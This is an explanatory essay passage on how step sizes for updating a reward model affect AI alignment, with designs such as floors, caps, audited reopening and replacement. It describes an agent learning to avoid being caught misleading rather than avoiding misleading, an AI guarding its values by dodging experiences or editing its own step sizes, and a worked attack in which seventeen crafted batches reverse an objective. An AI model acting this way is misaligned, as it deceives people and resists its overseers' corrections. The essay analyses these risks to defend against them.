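Byrnes thinks it is too crude to set the step size to zero after a fixed time. Stopping early helps against ordinary overfitting because a network tends to learn the real pattern before the noise. But an agent might learn "don't get caught misleading people" before "don't mislead people", because people get annoyed only when they notice. Stopping early would then preserve the wrong value.

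Byrnes suggests that human compassion depends on a more selective freeze, in which the brain updates its model of other people only when people are physically present. At other times the step size would be zero, but the model would still respond to thoughts about people. This would explain why most of us don't learn to betray absent friends whenever it would benefit us.

An agent could also control its own updates. Byrnes avoids cigarettes so that he won't start wanting them, and an AI could avoid experiences that would change its values, or edit its own step sizes. Byrnes expects agents with long-term goals to protect their values like this by default, though not inevitably, since people often welcome changes in what they value. Whether this protection is good depends on whether the agent's values are good when it begins.

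One commenter on the essay doubted that the human example applies to far more capable agents, because people may not pursue their goals hard enough to think of protecting those goals. Another argued that language models already apply moral ideas sensibly to unfamiliar cases, and that much of human morality comes from culture rather than instinct. Byrnes agreed that today's language models are basically fine, but credits this to imitating human writing and expects that imitation to matter less as reinforcement learning plays a larger part. A third commenter proposed treating the reward function as a starting point and raising an AI somewhat as parents raise a child. Byrnes replied that the training environment matters too, but can't make up for a bad reward function.

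### Reopening on surprise or on command

These arguments are reasons not to let errors alone set a reward model's step size. Suppose the tiny reward model has settled at the right value, w = −1, with a step size of 0.001, and a rule raises the step size to 0.1 after ten surprising batches in a row. Someone then supplies batches that all indicate +1. The first ten move w by 0.02, and the next seven move it past zero. With the step size fixed at 0.001, the same attack would take 693 batches instead of 17.

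A policy can also produce surprise if people compare its answers and it writes kinds of answers for which the reward model predicts those comparisons badly. It can prevent surprise too, as when the grid agent avoided its parents and so never heard an unexpected answer. An error-driven rule would not have reopened that agent's objective.

If the step size rises only on command, surprising data can't reopen the model, but a mistake lasts until someone notices it. If a mistake affects 1% of prompts, 100 random checks will miss it 37% of the time, and 300 will miss it 5% of the time. Checkers who share the original judges' mistakes will miss those mistakes however many cases they examine.

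A compromise is to let surprise trigger an investigation and have a person decide whether to reopen the objective. The reward model would respond more slowly to a real change, and an attacker could still waste the investigators' time, but seventeen bad batches could no longer reverse the objective by themselves.

### Four designs

None of the works above tests the following designs against one another. The comparison follows from the update rule and the arguments so far.

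| Design | Failure it prevents | Failure it permits |
|---|---|---|
| A floor under the step size | The model stops responding to evidence | Persistent bad data overwrite a correct objective |
| A ceiling on the step size | A short burst of bad data reverses the objective | Small steps add up, and urgent corrections are slow |
| Reopening only on audited data | The policy or outsiders steer the model with unchecked data | The auditors are wrong or check the wrong cases |
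| Replacement by a separately trained version | Damage in the old network limits the correction | Mistakes last until the replacement, which may inherit them through its data |

A floor on the step size lets enough good data correct any error, however old, but it also lets the same amount of bad data do equal harm to a correct value. If the step size is capped at 0.001, thirty bad batches can close at most 3% of the gap between the current value and the one they indicate, but an attacker who keeps supplying bad batches can still move the value further.

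Limiting the sum of the step sizes over a period gives better protection, because sending more data then has no further effect. With a limit of 0.1 per month, reversing the sign of w would take about seven months, which gives people time to notice. A legitimate correction would take just as long, unless someone had the authority to lift the limit. Byrnes once considered a related limit for an AI with one manually installed goal. The AI's other desires could keep changing but never become strong enough to compete with that goal. Byrnes has since become more pessimistic about that plan.

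The safest audited data, by Armstrong and colleagues' standard, would be comparisons that the current policy had no part in producing. But a reward model trained only on those would be unreliable on the answers the policy now generates, and that unreliability is a main reason to refit it. A reasonable compromise is to use the policy's answers but have people choose the prompts and judge the answers without seeing the reward model's scores. The policy could still influence the judges through its answers.

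Replacing a reward model lets developers test the new one beside the old one and switch back if the new one is worse. For current reward models, replacement on audited data seems the best default, because training a reward model takes little compute compared with training the language model it is built on. Small updates between replacements make sense where preferences change quickly, with a limit on their total.

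Someone still has to choose the auditors. If half of a model's users like long answers and half like short ones, drawing all the auditors from one half moves w towards +1, and drawing them from the other half moves it towards −1. The developer can therefore push w towards the value it prefers by choosing the auditors. Publishing how they were chosen would at least let users who disagree see where the scores came from. The policy itself should have no permission to change the reward model, its step size or the list of auditors. No step-size schedule can enforce this, so engineers have to do it through access controls.
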